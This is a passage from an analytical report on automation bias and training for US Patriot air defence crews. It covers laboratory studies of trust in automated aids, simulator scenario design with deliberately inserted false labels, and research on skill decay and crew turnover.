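The wrong label on the Tornado resembles the Berlin aid's wrong diagnosis, while the friendly replies missing from Gettysburg's display are closer to the alarms the aid failed to give. Practice with one of these problems might not prepare a crew for the other, so the Berlin experiments support Hawley and Mares's warning against simply copying the anomalies of 2003.

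There is still little evidence that the protection is this narrow. Bahner and colleagues had only 23 usable participants, and an experiment of that size can easily miss a small benefit. But trainers can act on the finding with little effort by including wrong labels, false tracks and missing information in the same programme.

### Looking without seeing

Eleven of Reichenbach's 88 students accepted the final wrong diagnosis. Records of their mouse clicks show that six had skipped some of the data they needed, while the other five had called up all the data that would have shown the diagnosis to be wrong.

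The researchers stopped the simulation immediately and asked the students what they had seen. Four of those five could not report it correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, although the display had shown a much lower figure. The fifth remembered the contradictory data correctly but could give no clear reason for accepting the diagnosis anyway. Reichenbach and colleagues call the more common problem "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that a person checks the data without taking it in.

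This may help explain why Skitka's order to verify had so little effect. People can obey such an order by moving their eyes or clicking a button. In a Patriot shelter, an evaluator who sees an operator call up a track's speed could easily record a successful check. If the operator also had to say the speed aloud and explain whether it was consistent with a missile, the evaluator would learn whether the operator had understood it.

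Even then, the operator might understand the number but reach the wrong conclusion. The evaluator would still know which part of the check had failed, and the crew could practise that part.

### Trust in AI advice

The Berlin students learned how their system worked before they encountered its failures. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied people whose knowledge of the technology varied much more. In a survey experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify military aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm.

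People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the answers.

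A newly certified Patriot operator might be in a similar position, trained enough to use the computer but not enough to know where it fails. Patriot soldiers ranked poor understanding of the system as their worst problem. If the pattern holds for new operators, a short course that mainly teaches what the system can do could increase their trust in it before it improves their judgement.

Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time, rather than teaching people about AI and measuring how their bias changed. Those who knew a lot about AI probably also differed from the others in education, work and interests. General knowledge of AI is also different from knowing how Patriot classifies a track. The study is a good reason to test operators at several stages of training, but it does not show that beginners must go through a period of excessive trust.

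Recent research on doctors shows that specialists can rely on automation too much or too little. A newsletter by Patel describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional help from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three cases. These physicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for those who received error-free suggestions. The share who put the correct diagnosis first was also 18.3 percentage points lower. If this difference came entirely from the three cases with errors, it was about 37 points on those cases.

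Patel concludes that education cannot solve the problem. The trial does show that trained physicians remained vulnerable, but both of its groups were trained, and they differed in the advice they received. Without an untrained group for comparison, the trial cannot show how much the course helped.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists, on average, gave AI predictions too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, but extra information about the patient did. A training programme that only warned these radiologists about automation bias could have made their main error worse.

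The radiologists also treated their own information and the AI's prediction as independent, although both depended partly on the same evidence. Someone who does this counts the shared evidence twice and becomes too confident when the AI agrees with them. Air defence crews could make the same mistake. Before the F/A-18 shootdown, each further report of a missile made the Patriot crews more certain. A crew that checks the computer's label against data from the same radar needs to know how much of that data the computer has already used.

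### The CSET comparison of Patriot and Aegis

In a November 2024 CSET study, Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis to show how an organisation's training, procedures and policies affect automation bias. Kahn had earlier worked with Horowitz on the aircraft identification experiment, which studied individual users.

CSET argues that the Army built its practice for automatic engagement around trust in the system, while the Navy's doctrine and certification put more weight on human judgement. On this account, the organisation may have partly taught operators their bias. A soldier who has learned to engage early and trust the display is following instructions, and a lecture on automation bias would contradict the rest of the soldier's training.

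This fits the findings of the inquiries into the Tornado's loss, and it may help explain why simple instructions work poorly in laboratories. Skitka's students were told to check the aid, but it was usually right and they had other tasks to do, so they kept benefiting from following it. A service that wants crews to check would have to reward checking in its ordinary exercises.

Comparing Patriot and Aegis can't isolate the effect of policy because they differ in too many other ways, including team size and the conditions in which they fought. Nobody has run the experiment that would separate these causes, in which similar crews would use one system under two sets of rules.

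A month after CSET published its study, USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet. One failure cannot refute the study's claim about how two organisations generally behave, but it shows that a crew can misinterpret what is missing from its display even when its service's doctrine favours human judgement.

### From students to crews under threat

Very few behavioural experiments on automation bias have used military participants. Research on pilots gives little reason to expect crews to do better than students, even though crews know their equipment far better than a student knows a simulation after a few hours. Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more likely to miss events that the automation had failed to report. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the field, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found automation bias in experts as well as beginners,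 and in teams as well as individuals.

The review also states that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias. The laboratory results are more hopeful but compatible with this, since a remedy can reduce errors substantially without preventing all of them. Explaining the errors and practising with failures each reduced them, but some people still accepted bad advice after either one. Manzey helped to run the Berlin experiments, so he knew their results.

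The percentages will not apply to a Patriot crew. Even among Berlin students without relevant practice, the share who accepted a wrong diagnosis ranged from about three-quarters in one experiment to a fifth in another, which used a different version of the aid and different entry requirements. Because the results varied this much within one laboratory, nobody can work out from them how many shootdowns a training course would prevent.

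Checking was also unusually easy in the laboratory experiments. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, and the Berlin students could look up everything they needed to test a diagnosis. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no source of information that was always right, and the lack of a transponder reply made the wrong label look more convincing. Crews would have to practise what to do when a check gives an ambiguous or misleading answer, as well as be reminded to check.

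Fear could change the results in either direction. A crew that believes a missile is coming may pay closer attention than a paid student, or it may fixate on the threat and stop considering other explanations. Reichenbach's students checked more without becoming significantly slower, which is promising, but they risked nothing by taking another look. A crew must weigh the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft against the risk of being hit by a missile.

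## Simulator scenarios and preparation for rare events

Patriot's errors are rare and come without warning, so crews can practise catching them only if someone creates them in a simulator. What crews learn depends on the simulator and on the scenario, which is the script of aircraft, missiles, messages and faults that the simulator presents.

### What crews train on

Patriot's own consoles can serve as simulators. *Training Devices and Aerial Targets*, an undated chapter of a US Army manual, describes training software built into the fighting equipment. The software shows simulated air battles on the displays in the shelter, and crews use it to practise detecting, identifying and engaging targets while an enemy jams the radar. They train on the real controls with the people they would work with in combat.

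Hawley and colleagues doubted that the real consoles suit every stage of training. A highly automated system leaves a beginner little to do, and the built-in software reproduces that problem.

The manual describes a classroom Conduct of Fire Trainer with eight copies of the battery and battalion consoles and one instructor station. Instructors could train one battery, link several, or simulate up to four battalions. Of the twelve Patriot devices in the chapter, only this trainer and the built-in software let people practise fighting an air battle. The other ten are for tasks such as setting up the radar, handling missile canisters, operating radios and replacing parts.

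*Simulator helps ADA students train for fight* (Sherman, 2012) describes a newer classroom system that students at Fort Sill began using in June 2012. Its networked console mock-ups represent a whole Patriot battalion, and it records each battle so that instructors can review it afterwards and point out what the students missed. Three 25-foot screens in a 100-person auditorium show the battle in three dimensions. Phil Puckett, a chief warrant officer, told Sherman that when an operator selects an F-16's track, the audience sees a model of an F-16 in flight. In a review, this view could make a false label memorable, because students could compare the aircraft with the symbol they had believed. Puckett said the system grew out of lessons from the 2003 war. He also expected it to develop soldiers' muscle memory, which is more useful for drills than for judging a doubtful track.

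Raytheon's Reconfigurable Tabletop Trainer, a personal computer with two 30-inch screens, is small enough to travel. Weirauch reports in *Modernize the System* that the company had supplied it to deployed units as well as to the school. The trainer runs part of Patriot's operational software. According to Scott Gavin, who led Raytheon's work on Patriot training devices, this removes the delay before a software update reaches the trainer. A crew that practises on an old version could learn to expect errors that the update has fixed and miss any it has introduced. Gavin was describing his own company's product, and Weirauch cites no independent test of it.

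Israel has its own simulator, with ten command posts and an instructor's post. According to Airforce Technology's *Patriot simulator*, Israeli soldiers no longer have to travel to the United States to train.

Public accounts from 2026 are vaguer about what American crews use. Coyer filmed Patriot operators in classroom training at Fort Sill in July but named no device. In February, local school students tried an "Integrated Command and Fire Control Trainer" there. Johnson (2026) writes in *Lawton Public Schools AIM Program Visits Fort Sill* that soldiers train on it to detect, track and engage airborne threats, but does not name the weapon it simulates. The Army also ordered a classroom of 12 networked desktop stations for Fort Sill, according to Halldale's *Army Contracts Virtual Trainer for Air Defense Platform* (2026), but these are for Sergeant Stout, a short-range system.

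Crews also train on the real equipment. The 69th Air Defense Artillery Brigade's *Delta Battery conducts site establishment during operational readiness exercise* (2026) describes soldiers at Fort Hood positioning launchers and an engagement control station and connecting the cables. It is unclear which simulator most Patriot crews now use for their practice battles, or how many hours they spend on it.

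### How realistic the equipment has to be

Graves and colleagues concluded that teaching people to think through an air battle may not require a faithful simulation of a classified system. In their view, trainees need scenarios with the kinds of problems they would meet in operations. If this is right, battalions could do much of their decision training on ordinary laptops, without waiting for a simulator or a secure room.

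The evidence that crews learn as much from less realistic simulators is weak. It comes from the trial of the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer, in which soldiers rated their own improvement and no group trained on anything more realistic. The trial shows that soldiers will engage seriously with still pictures of a fictional battle, but not that they learned as much as they would have in a mock-up of the shelter.

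Hawley and Mares put more weight on realism, at least for advanced training. Citing the psychologist Steve Kozlowski, they argued that people best learn to adapt when they train in intact crews in a realistic setting.

The two views are compatible if different skills need different kinds of realism. A still picture is enough to teach someone why a slow, level track is unlikely to be a ballistic missile. Trainees need the real tabs and switches to practise finding that track's speed within ten seconds, and they need a tactical control officer in the exercise to practise challenging one.

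Some skills also require the simulator's computer to behave like Patriot's. The British inquiry thought the Tornado's label would probably have changed if the crew had waited. Crews can learn how labels change only on a simulator that recalculates them as a track moves. If the instructor types in a fixed label, waiting never changes it, and the crew may learn not to wait.

Long stretches of boredom are hard to simulate because few battalions are likely to give up a simulator and a crew for ten hours. The equipment could easily show a quiet sky for that long before the first threat.

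An experiment could compare the two kinds of realism by training some crews on laptops and others in mock-ups, using the same scenarios, and then testing all of them on new battles in a real shelter. The Army once had an early version of a suitable platform. *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command* (Hawley, 1994) describes a simulation that ran on an ordinary personal computer because military budgets would not cover an expensive research facility. The finished version was meant to let researchers vary how much of the work the computer did and record how operators performed. The first prototype was complete in January 1993, but the report is a research plan and contains no results on training.

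### From job analysis to feedback

Hawley and Mares warned commanders not to mistake a simulator for training. They define training as job-relevant practice with feedback. In air defence, the scenarios make up most of the curriculum. They recommended a design cycle adapted from the psychologist Janis Cannon-Bowers and her colleagues.

The cycle starts with a job analysis, which establishes what operators do and decide. The designers use it to list the skills operators need, then turn the list into learning objectives. The objectives determine the events in the scenario, because trainees can practise a decision only if something on the screen requires it. The designers then choose performance measures, which are observable actions that show whether the trainee did the task, and set standards for how well it must be done. After the scenario, the instructor works out why any performance fell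 short, explains the reasons to the crew and lets them try again.

Suppose a trainer wants crews to check the label the system gives a track before acting on it, and the job analysis shows that a neighbouring battery often has information the crew lacks. The trainer therefore sets an objective for tracks that have given no friendly reply. Before firing, the crew should check the track's speed and height and, if there is time, consult someone outside the battery.

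In one invented scenario, a friendly cargo aircraft with a broken transponder turns towards its airfield after twelve minutes, and the display labels it a cruise missile. The aircraft is flying too high and too slowly for a cruise missile, and the neighbouring battery has tracked it since take-off. Eight minutes later, a real cruise missile approaches along almost the same path. The scenario includes the real missile so that a crew can't pass the test by refusing to fire at anything.

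An observer records whether the assistant calls up the track's data and says aloud what they mean, and whether the officer contacts the neighbouring battery. The standard might require the crew to complete the data check within 20 seconds, hold fire on the aircraft, and engage the missile before it reaches the defended area.

If the crew shoots down a cargo aircraft in the simulator, the instructor looks for the point where the check failed. The assistant may have failed to look at the data, misread them, or noticed its slow speed and kept quiet. Or the officer may have heard the warning and fired anyway. Each failure calls for different practice. In the review, the instructor replays the moment when the crew had enough evidence to hold fire.

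Explaining something to crews once may not be enough. Hawley and colleagues cite research on air defence judgements by Ann Bisantz and others, who argued that people have to practise applying their knowledge consistently. An assistant who knows how fast cargo aircraft fly may still forget to use that knowledge when the screen is busy.

The job analysis is the step most likely to be done poorly, because a thorough one is slow and expensive. Hawley and colleagues observed that training developers are tempted to update an old task list instead. In a 2003 report on military training, the Defense Science Board called this the Army's "original sin", because the mistakes carry over into every later step. Patriot training is especially vulnerable because its crews now face a much wider range of targets.

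Air battles also don't fit the usual task list, because crews can reach equally good results in different ways. An evaluator with a fixed checklist might mark down a crew for calling the neighbouring battery before looking up the speed. The measures should therefore record whether the crew made the necessary checks in time, regardless of order.

### How often a scenario can be reused

Hawley and Mares estimated that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and begin to "game" it, following the remembered script instead of assessing the situation. They presented no data for the number, so it is best read as a rule of thumb from people who had watched a lot of training. A surprise probably loses its value sooner, because a crew that remembers the cargo aircraft in the twelfth minute can hold fire without checking anything.

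Under this rule, a crew that fights two practice battles a week would need about 35 scenarios a year. If one battle each week contains a surprise that works only once, the crew would also need 52 surprises a year. Battalions could share this material, but their soldiers may tell other crews what to expect. Certification has the same problem, because a battalion that reuses its Table VIII battle may be testing what its crews have heard about it.

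A crew that has just made a mistake should get another attempt while the feedback on it is fresh. But crews that refight the same battle tend to repeat their earlier steps, as Graves and colleagues saw.

Hawley and colleagues wanted several scenarios for each skill, so that crews could try again without already knowing the answer. In the cargo aircraft example, the next version could bring the aircraft in from another direction, give it the correct label, or leave the neighbouring battery with outdated information. The crew would practise the same check each time and have to accept the result. Changing only the map and the timing would be less useful, because the crew could still remember that the suspicious track is friendly.

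Writing all these versions and checking that the evidence in each one supports the intended answer is a lot to ask of a battery trainer who has other duties. A central team could do it for the whole force, and would also be better placed to learn what different units had encountered.

### When one label in 500 is wrong

Suppose the system misclassifies one track in 500. The figures in this example are invented because the real rate is not public. A trainee who accepts every label without checking would then score 99.8 percent on a test graded by overall accuracy.

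In some jobs, even very high reliability is inadequate. An air traffic control manager told Hawley and colleagues that "99.9% operational reliability is not good enough for us", because it would mean several dozen noticeable incidents each working day.

A realistic error rate also gives crews almost no practice at catching the system's errors. If each simulated battle has 50 tracks, about 90 percent of battles contain no wrong labels. The 5th Battalion's task list has twelve air battles, and a crew that fought each of them once would have a 30 percent chance of finishing Table XII without seeing a wrong label.

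Trainers can solve this by making errors more common in the simulator. If one label in ten is wrong, a crew sees about five wrong labels per simulated battle. Suppose a trainee learns a check that catches 90 percent of the wrong labels but also rejects 5 percent of the correct ones. The table shows what happens when the trainee uses this check in a real battle.

| Per 1,000 tracks | Training: 1 label in 10 wrong | Battle: 1 label in 500 wrong |
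|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 100 | 2 |
| Wrong labels caught | 90 | 1.8 |
| Correct labels rejected | 45 | 49.9 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 67% | 3% |
| Overall accuracy with the check | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| Overall accuracy when accepting every label | 90.0% | 99.8% |

The trainee learns a level of suspicion that suits the simulator, where the check works better than accepting every label. In battle, the same check produces about 50 mistaken rejections for every two wrong labels, and some of the rejected tracks may be real missiles.

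Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether crews trust or doubt the system's labels too readily, because it counts a lost aircraft, a missed missile and a misidentified drone as equal mistakes. Evaluators would learn more from separate scores for wrong labels caught and correct labels rejected. The harm done by mistaken doubts also depends on how the crew responds to them. Fifty mistaken doubts lead to 50 extra calls if the crew checks each one with the next battery, but they may do far more harm if there is no time to call.

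A better approach is to teach crews where errors are likely. Suppose both wrong labels fall among 40 tracks that are descending and have given no friendly reply. A crew that applies its check only to those 40 catches 1.8 wrong labels on average and rejects 1.9 correct ones. It makes 2.1 mistakes per 1,000 tracks, almost the same as a crew that accepts every label, but it catches 90 percent of the wrong labels.

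Hawley and colleagues call this "situation-specific trust". Citing the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, they wanted training to cover how reliable the system is, why it fails, and which conditions make failure more likely.

Experiments with imperfect automated aids suggest limits on how far trainers should raise the simulated computer's error rate. Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder found in 2005 that people could manage an imperfect aid if someone had warned them what kind of errors it made and why. An aid that was right less than 75 percent of the time was worse than no aid. If that threshold holds for air defence, a simulator in which more than a quarter of the computer's labels are wrong would teach crews to ignore the computer, because they would do better without it.

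Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman reported in 2002 that people checked the underlying information less carefully when an aid recommended a decision or an action, as Patriot does. They also argued that failures do more harm when the automation is more reliable. Hawley and colleagues don't give the size of these effects or the number of people tested, so a trainer can't use the results to decide whether one wrong label in ten is better than one in fifty.

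A low error rate may be enough to keep crews checking. Students in Berlin who had seen their aid fail once kept checking it carefully through twenty correct diagnoses. A trainer could therefore begin with frequent errors, so that crews learn what to look for, and then make them rarer. The trainer would also need to tell crews that errors are much more common in the simulator than in real operation. Hawley and colleagues thought that training for unreliable automation still needed a great deal of research, and this sequence would be reasonable to test.

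A trainer can follow both the advice to warn people and the Defense Science Board's call for unbriefed surprises. The trainer can explain the kinds of error the system makes without revealing whether the day's simulated battle contains one.

### Why replaying 2003 is not enough

Teaching crews where errors cluster is effective only while the errors stay there. In the example above, the crew checks 40 tracks and accepts the other 960. If a software update or an unfamiliar enemy weapon produces wrong labels among those 960, the crew will miss them all.

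Scenarios copied from the 2003 shootdowns have the same limitation. Suppose a crew practises the Tornado case until it learns that an "anti-radiation missile" on a friendly return route is probably a jet. The crew would handle a repeat of that case better, but the lesson wouldn't help with a false ballistic missile track, or with an aircraft whose friendly label is missing, as on Gettysburg's display. It could also get the crew killed if a real anti-radiation missile came in along that route.

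Rasmussen, the engineer who sorted human performance into skills, rules and knowledge, gave three reasons why training may not prepare people for extreme situations in automated systems. Trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has found. They may be able to predict a fault without knowing how the system will behave when it occurs. Finally, a fault becomes routine once it is in the training programme. Trainees come to see it as an isolated problem with a known answer, although it may be an example of a class of problems.

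Trainers can do little about undiscovered faults, but they can keep practice on known ones from becoming rote. Hawley and Mares, citing the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, warned that even training built around difficult problems can mislead people into believing they have seen every kind. An instructor could guard against this by asking a crew to compare several cases and find checks that would have helped in more than one.

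For the Tornado, the F/A-18 and Gettysburg's target, a crew might think to ask whether the track's movement fits its label, whether anyone with a different source of information agrees, and what should happen next if the label is right. The last question is useful even when nobody has seen the fault before, because a landing aircraft, unlike an attacking missile, will eventually slow down. But it takes time to answer, and the crew has to decide how long it can safely wait.

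Testing crews on an error they have never practised shows whether they have learned something general. For example, crews could train on false missile labels and then face a battle in which friendly replies stop appearing. The Berlin experiments suggest that crews that have practised only one kind of error would do poorly on such a test. Crews with more varied practice might do better.

Near misses are a good source of new scenarios. Hawley and colleagues recommended the habits that Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe described in organisations that have few accidents despite dangerous and unpredictable work, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. These organisations study small lapses as signs that something may be wrong with the whole system. A Patriot force could do the same by turning each strange track that a deployed crew reports into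 a scenario for other crews. In 2003, a battery in Jordan reported false tracks, but the reports never reached the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

Weick and Sutcliffe's evidence is limited because organisations chosen for their good records can't show which of their habits produced those records. Copying the habits may also be difficult. Hawley and colleagues noted that nuclear submarine crews and air traffic controllers had to build distinct cultures that sometimes put them at odds with their parent organisations. Weick and Sutcliffe also cautioned that people find it hard to stay constantly wary of their own operations.

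## Skill loss and the time crews stay in post

A Patriot crew can lose skill when its members forget what they practised or when less experienced people replace them. Psychologists have measured forgetting in hundreds of studies, but apparently none of these studied a Patriot crew. There is much less public evidence on how long crew members stay in their jobs.

### How fast trained skills fade

Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill over a period without use. In most studies of it, people train on a task, take a test, go without practice for days or months, and then take the test again. To compare tasks, researchers divide the drop in the average score by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. After a drop of one standard deviation, the average person would score lower than about 84 percent of people who had just finished training.

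Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, gathered 189 results from 53 articles and used 178 of them in their main analysis:

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | About 0 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
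| 91–180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 1.27 |

The loss doesn't rise steadily with time. People who went one to two weeks without practice seem to have lost more than people who went most of a year, which is hard to believe of any single skill. The studies in each row used different tasks, so the table mixes the effect of time with the effect of the task. 88 percent of the data came from laboratories, and only three results cover more than a year.

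A much larger review by the psychologists Corey Tatel and Phillip Ackerman, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combines 1,344 results from 457 reports to estimate how fast people lose skills. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, and people had lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months. They took about 13 months to lose half of their gains in speed.

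An operator who returns to the console after a long break might therefore work almost as fast as before but make more mistakes. Arthur and colleagues found the same pattern, with an average loss of 1.00 on accuracy and 0.32 on speed. A commander who judges a crew by its speed could miss the loss of accuracy.

The monthly rate applies to skills that involve movement. The dissertation behind the review, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), excluded tasks that people complete only by speaking or by recognising the right answer. The rate would therefore cover selecting a track with a cursor but not deciding that its label is wrong. Nearly half of the delays in the dissertation's main analysis were a week or less, so the estimates for six months or a year depend on far fewer studies.

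Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more skill on mental tasks (1.15) than on physical tasks (0.75). Part of the difference may come from scoring, because the studies scored mental tasks on accuracy more often than physical ones. Still, the result gives some reason to expect that a crew's judgement fades faster than its handling of the console.

Skill loss depended most on whether the setting of the later test resembled that of the original training. The average loss was 0.94 when it did and 2.07 when it did not, although only four results fell into the second group. That group is closer to the situation of a crew that learns to question labels in a classroom and then has to do it in the shelter, late in a long shift.

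### Forgetting a procedure and forgetting a judgement

*User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) describes a method the Army Research Institute offered trainers for predicting how fast soldiers would forget a particular task. Someone who knows the task answers up to ten questions about it and adds up the points. The higher the total, the longer soldiers should remember the task. The developers derived the method from tests of soldiers in the field. They scored infantry, artillery and tank tasks, but no air defence tasks.

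The table applies their questions to two Patriot tasks: preparing the engagement control station for action using a clear checklist, and deciding within half a minute whether a track labelled as a ballistic missile is real. The answers are illustrative, and an experienced operator might change some of them.

| Question | Preparing the station | Judging the track |
|---|---|---|
| Does the soldier use a checklist or other aid? | Yes: 1 | No: 0 |
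| How good is the aid? | Very good: 25 | Does not apply |
| How many steps are there? | More than ten: 0 | Two to five: 14 |
| Do the steps have a fixed order? | All do: 5 | None do: 10 |
| Does the task itself show whether each step is right? | For most steps: 19 | No: 0 |
| Is there a time limit? | Yes, easy to meet: 35 | Yes, hard to meet: 0 |
| How demanding is the thinking? | Simple: 28 | Very complex: 0 |
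| How many facts must the soldier remember? | One to three: 18 | More than eight: 0 |
| How hard are the facts to remember? | Not hard: 31 | Very hard: 0 |
| How much motor skill does the task need? | A little: 0 | A little: 0 |
| **Total** | **162** | **24** |

In the manual's example, a score of 140 means that 36 percent of soldiers in a unit can still do the task correctly 16 weeks after they last practised it. By that measure, somewhat more than 36 percent should still be able to prepare the station, and far fewer should be able to judge the track. The two tasks' scores are 138 points apart, so changing one or two answers would not close the gap.

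An excellent checklist earns 56 points under this method, more than any other answer, so rewriting a poor one would be cheap and might help with the procedure as much as another training session. It would help less with the judgement, because Rose and colleagues warn that such aids are less useful for higher thought processes. A card on the console could remind an operator to check the track's speed and height and to ask a neighbouring battery, but the operator would still have to know what the answers meant.

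Raters using this method consider how the Army tests a task rather than how soldiers perform it in combat. If the test is easier than combat, the method will underestimate skill loss.

The evidence also conflicts on whether complexity speeds up forgetting. Rose and colleagues give complex thinking a low score for retention, but Tatel found that people retained complex tasks better than simple ones. He suggests that people put more attention and effort into learning complex tasks. His complex tasks also tended to be real-world ones, which people retained better than laboratory tasks, so he couldn't separate the two effects. A faster loss of judgement in Patriot crews is therefore plausible but unproven.

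Some crews may also never have developed much judgement to lose. Arthur and colleagues point out that retention hardly matters if people learned little in the first place. A crew that has rarely seen a false label in training still needs to learn how to handle one, and a short refresher will not be enough for that.

### What a quiet shift keeps in practice

There appears to be no public study in which Patriot operators were trained, left without practice and then tested again. The 5th Battalion's description of air battle skills as "highly perishable" is a judgement from experience. Soldiers say similar things about other military computer systems. In *The Training and Retention of Selected FBCB2 Operator Skills*, Goodwin, Dyer and colleagues (2007) studied 54 infantry captains who had taken a two-day course on a digital command system. They wrote that people commonly believed such skills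 to be highly perishable, but that there was little data on this.

Studies of unused skills do not apply to the parts of the job that a deployed crew does every day at its consoles, such as calling up track data, talking to the battalion's control post and following changes in the weapons control status. Tatel found that even occasional chances to perform a task slowed the loss of accuracy, so regular duty should maintain these skills. It may even improve them, since soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues that they had learned much about the system while deployed.

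Crews seldom have to step in and correct the system during a normal shift. An operator who accepts every label the system assigns is nearly always right and may never hear about the exceptions. Over many such shifts, crews get used to leaving the system alone and get no practice at intervening.

Hawley and Mares describe a "Catch-22" of supervisory control, in which designers automate a task because a machine can do it better than people, then expect people to notice when the machine has done it badly. Skill decay makes the problem worse. A crew fresh from demanding simulated battles may be able to catch an error in its first week on duty but less able by the tenth month, when the system could make its first serious error.

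Time on deployment can therefore be a poor measure of experience. A tactical control officer who has spent a year on alert knows the equipment, radio procedures and local air traffic much better than a new lieutenant does, but may not have practised doubting a label in all that time.

Simulated battles during a deployment could fill this gap, and Raytheon has supplied deployed units with a tabletop trainer. Tatel's finding suggests that infrequent sessions could help, although he found a benefit for accuracy but not for speed. The sessions would have to include false labels, and crews on long shifts would need enough rest to learn from them.

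### How long people stay at the console

Public sources don't make clear how long Patriot operators and officers usually stay at the console, or what share of them leave each year. Studies done for other purposes give a few hints. The operators whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed averaged under three years with Patriot, and just over half the soldiers in the Fort Bragg trial had been in their current job for six months or less. *Pfc. Diaz explains the Patriot Fire Control Enhancement Operator/Maintainer Role* (Shirley-Jones, 2025), filmed at Fort Hood, shows a tactical control assistant who was a private first class, the third-lowest enlisted rank.

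None of these examples is a representative sample, but they suggest that people often reach the console early in their careers. Promotion then tends to move them away from it. Tactical control officers are usually lieutenants, so an officer who becomes good at the job will probably soon be a captain with other duties. An enlisted operator who becomes a sergeant may spend more time supervising and training others.

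Warrant officers are the main exception, because they remain technical specialists and may remember several versions of the software and many unusual tracks. But the warrant officers Drzymala and colleagues interviewed mostly taught or evaluated crews, so the person with much of a battery's experience may not be at the console when a doubtful track appears. The crew benefits from that experience only if that person has had time to coach them.

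Turnover also changes a crew's membership more often than it replaces any one member. If each member of a three-person crew stays 24 months and departures are evenly spaced, someone leaves every eight months. The 5th Battalion gave soldiers nine months from arrival to reach Table XII, so the next person could leave before the newest one had finished training. The accompanying table shows the same calculation for other lengths of stay, which are invented because the real ones are not public.

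| Length of stay | Someone leaves every | Time together after the newest member's Table XII deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 6 months | None |
| 24 months | 8 months | None |
| 36 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 48 months | 16 months | 7 months |

Real departures are less regular, and some soldiers reach Table XII early. Even so, a battalion would struggle to keep fully certified crews together unless its soldiers stayed for three years or more. Illness, leave and schooling would further reduce the time crews have together.

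### The load on the force

In July 2025, General James Mingus, the Army's vice chief of staff, called Patriot the Army's "most stressed force element". *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter* (Trevithick, 2025) reports his figures. The Army had 15 Patriot battalions, but one was going through a major overhaul, which left 14. Three were assigned to the Indo-Pacific and one to Europe, and another had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days. The Army also had two training battalions in the United States, which could not deploy.

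Five hundred days, or more than 16 months, is about two and a half times as long as people in the retention studies took to lose half their gains in accuracy. This suggests only that the crews' skills may have faded, because the battalion was working throughout and may have run its own training. Its crews helped defend Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles in June 2025, so they had at least one night of real engagements.

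Mingus was describing how long the battalion had been away, and individual soldiers may have come and gone during that time. If the same soldiers stayed, they spent 500 days away from the schools and simulators at home, but if the Army rotated them, new crews had to form in the middle of a deployment.

The Army planned in 2025 to add a 16th, 17th and 18th battalion, and one for Guam. More battalions should eventually mean fewer or shorter deployments for each one and more time to train. But the Army can't recruit a warrant officer with ten years' experience of Patriot, so the new battalions will have to take most of their experienced people from the existing ones. If the Army spread the same number of experts evenly over 19 battalions instead of 15, each battalion would have about 21 percent fewer. The effect on crews would depend on how quickly the Army formed the new units, and Mingus gave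 no dates.

Mingus said that a new radar with all-round coverage and the Integrated Battle Command System would make 15 battalions worth about 30, partly because the Army could split up batteries and disperse them. The same soldiers would be able to defend more places, but the Army would not gain any more experts who know when to doubt a track. A dispersed crew could partly make up for this by consulting an expert elsewhere over the network, as long as the connection lasted.

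A heavy workload can also drive experienced people out of the Army. A commentary in Small Wars Journal on the merger of air defence specialties calls burnout "already a serious concern" and recommends that leaders offer soldiers incentives to stay. This is one publication's opinion, and measuring how much experience the Army loses this way would require figures on who leaves and why. Still, the concern is reasonable, because the Army must replace every operator who leaves early with someone who starts at Table I.

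### How often to test crews again

If crews lost accuracy at the average rate in the retention studies, annual certification would be too infrequent. By the next test, they would have lost well over half of what they had gained. With a test every three months, they would have lost between a quarter and a third. These figures are rough and come from other tasks, but they support testing every few months rather than timing tests to the deployment cycle.

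Frequent tests also give crews practice. In Tatel's analysis, occasional opportunities to practise slowed the loss of accuracy, and these included earlier retention tests. But a test gives practice only in what it contains, and a repeat of Table VIII might include no false labels.

Rose and colleagues designed their method to solve a similar problem. Units never have enough time to refresh everything, so they should focus on the tasks soldiers are about to forget. For a Patriot battalion, this could mean testing the full set of tasks once a year and running a short air battle with a doubtful track every few weeks. The short battle would take much less time than packing up and moving the battery, and it would exercise the skill that crews don't practise in ordinary duty.

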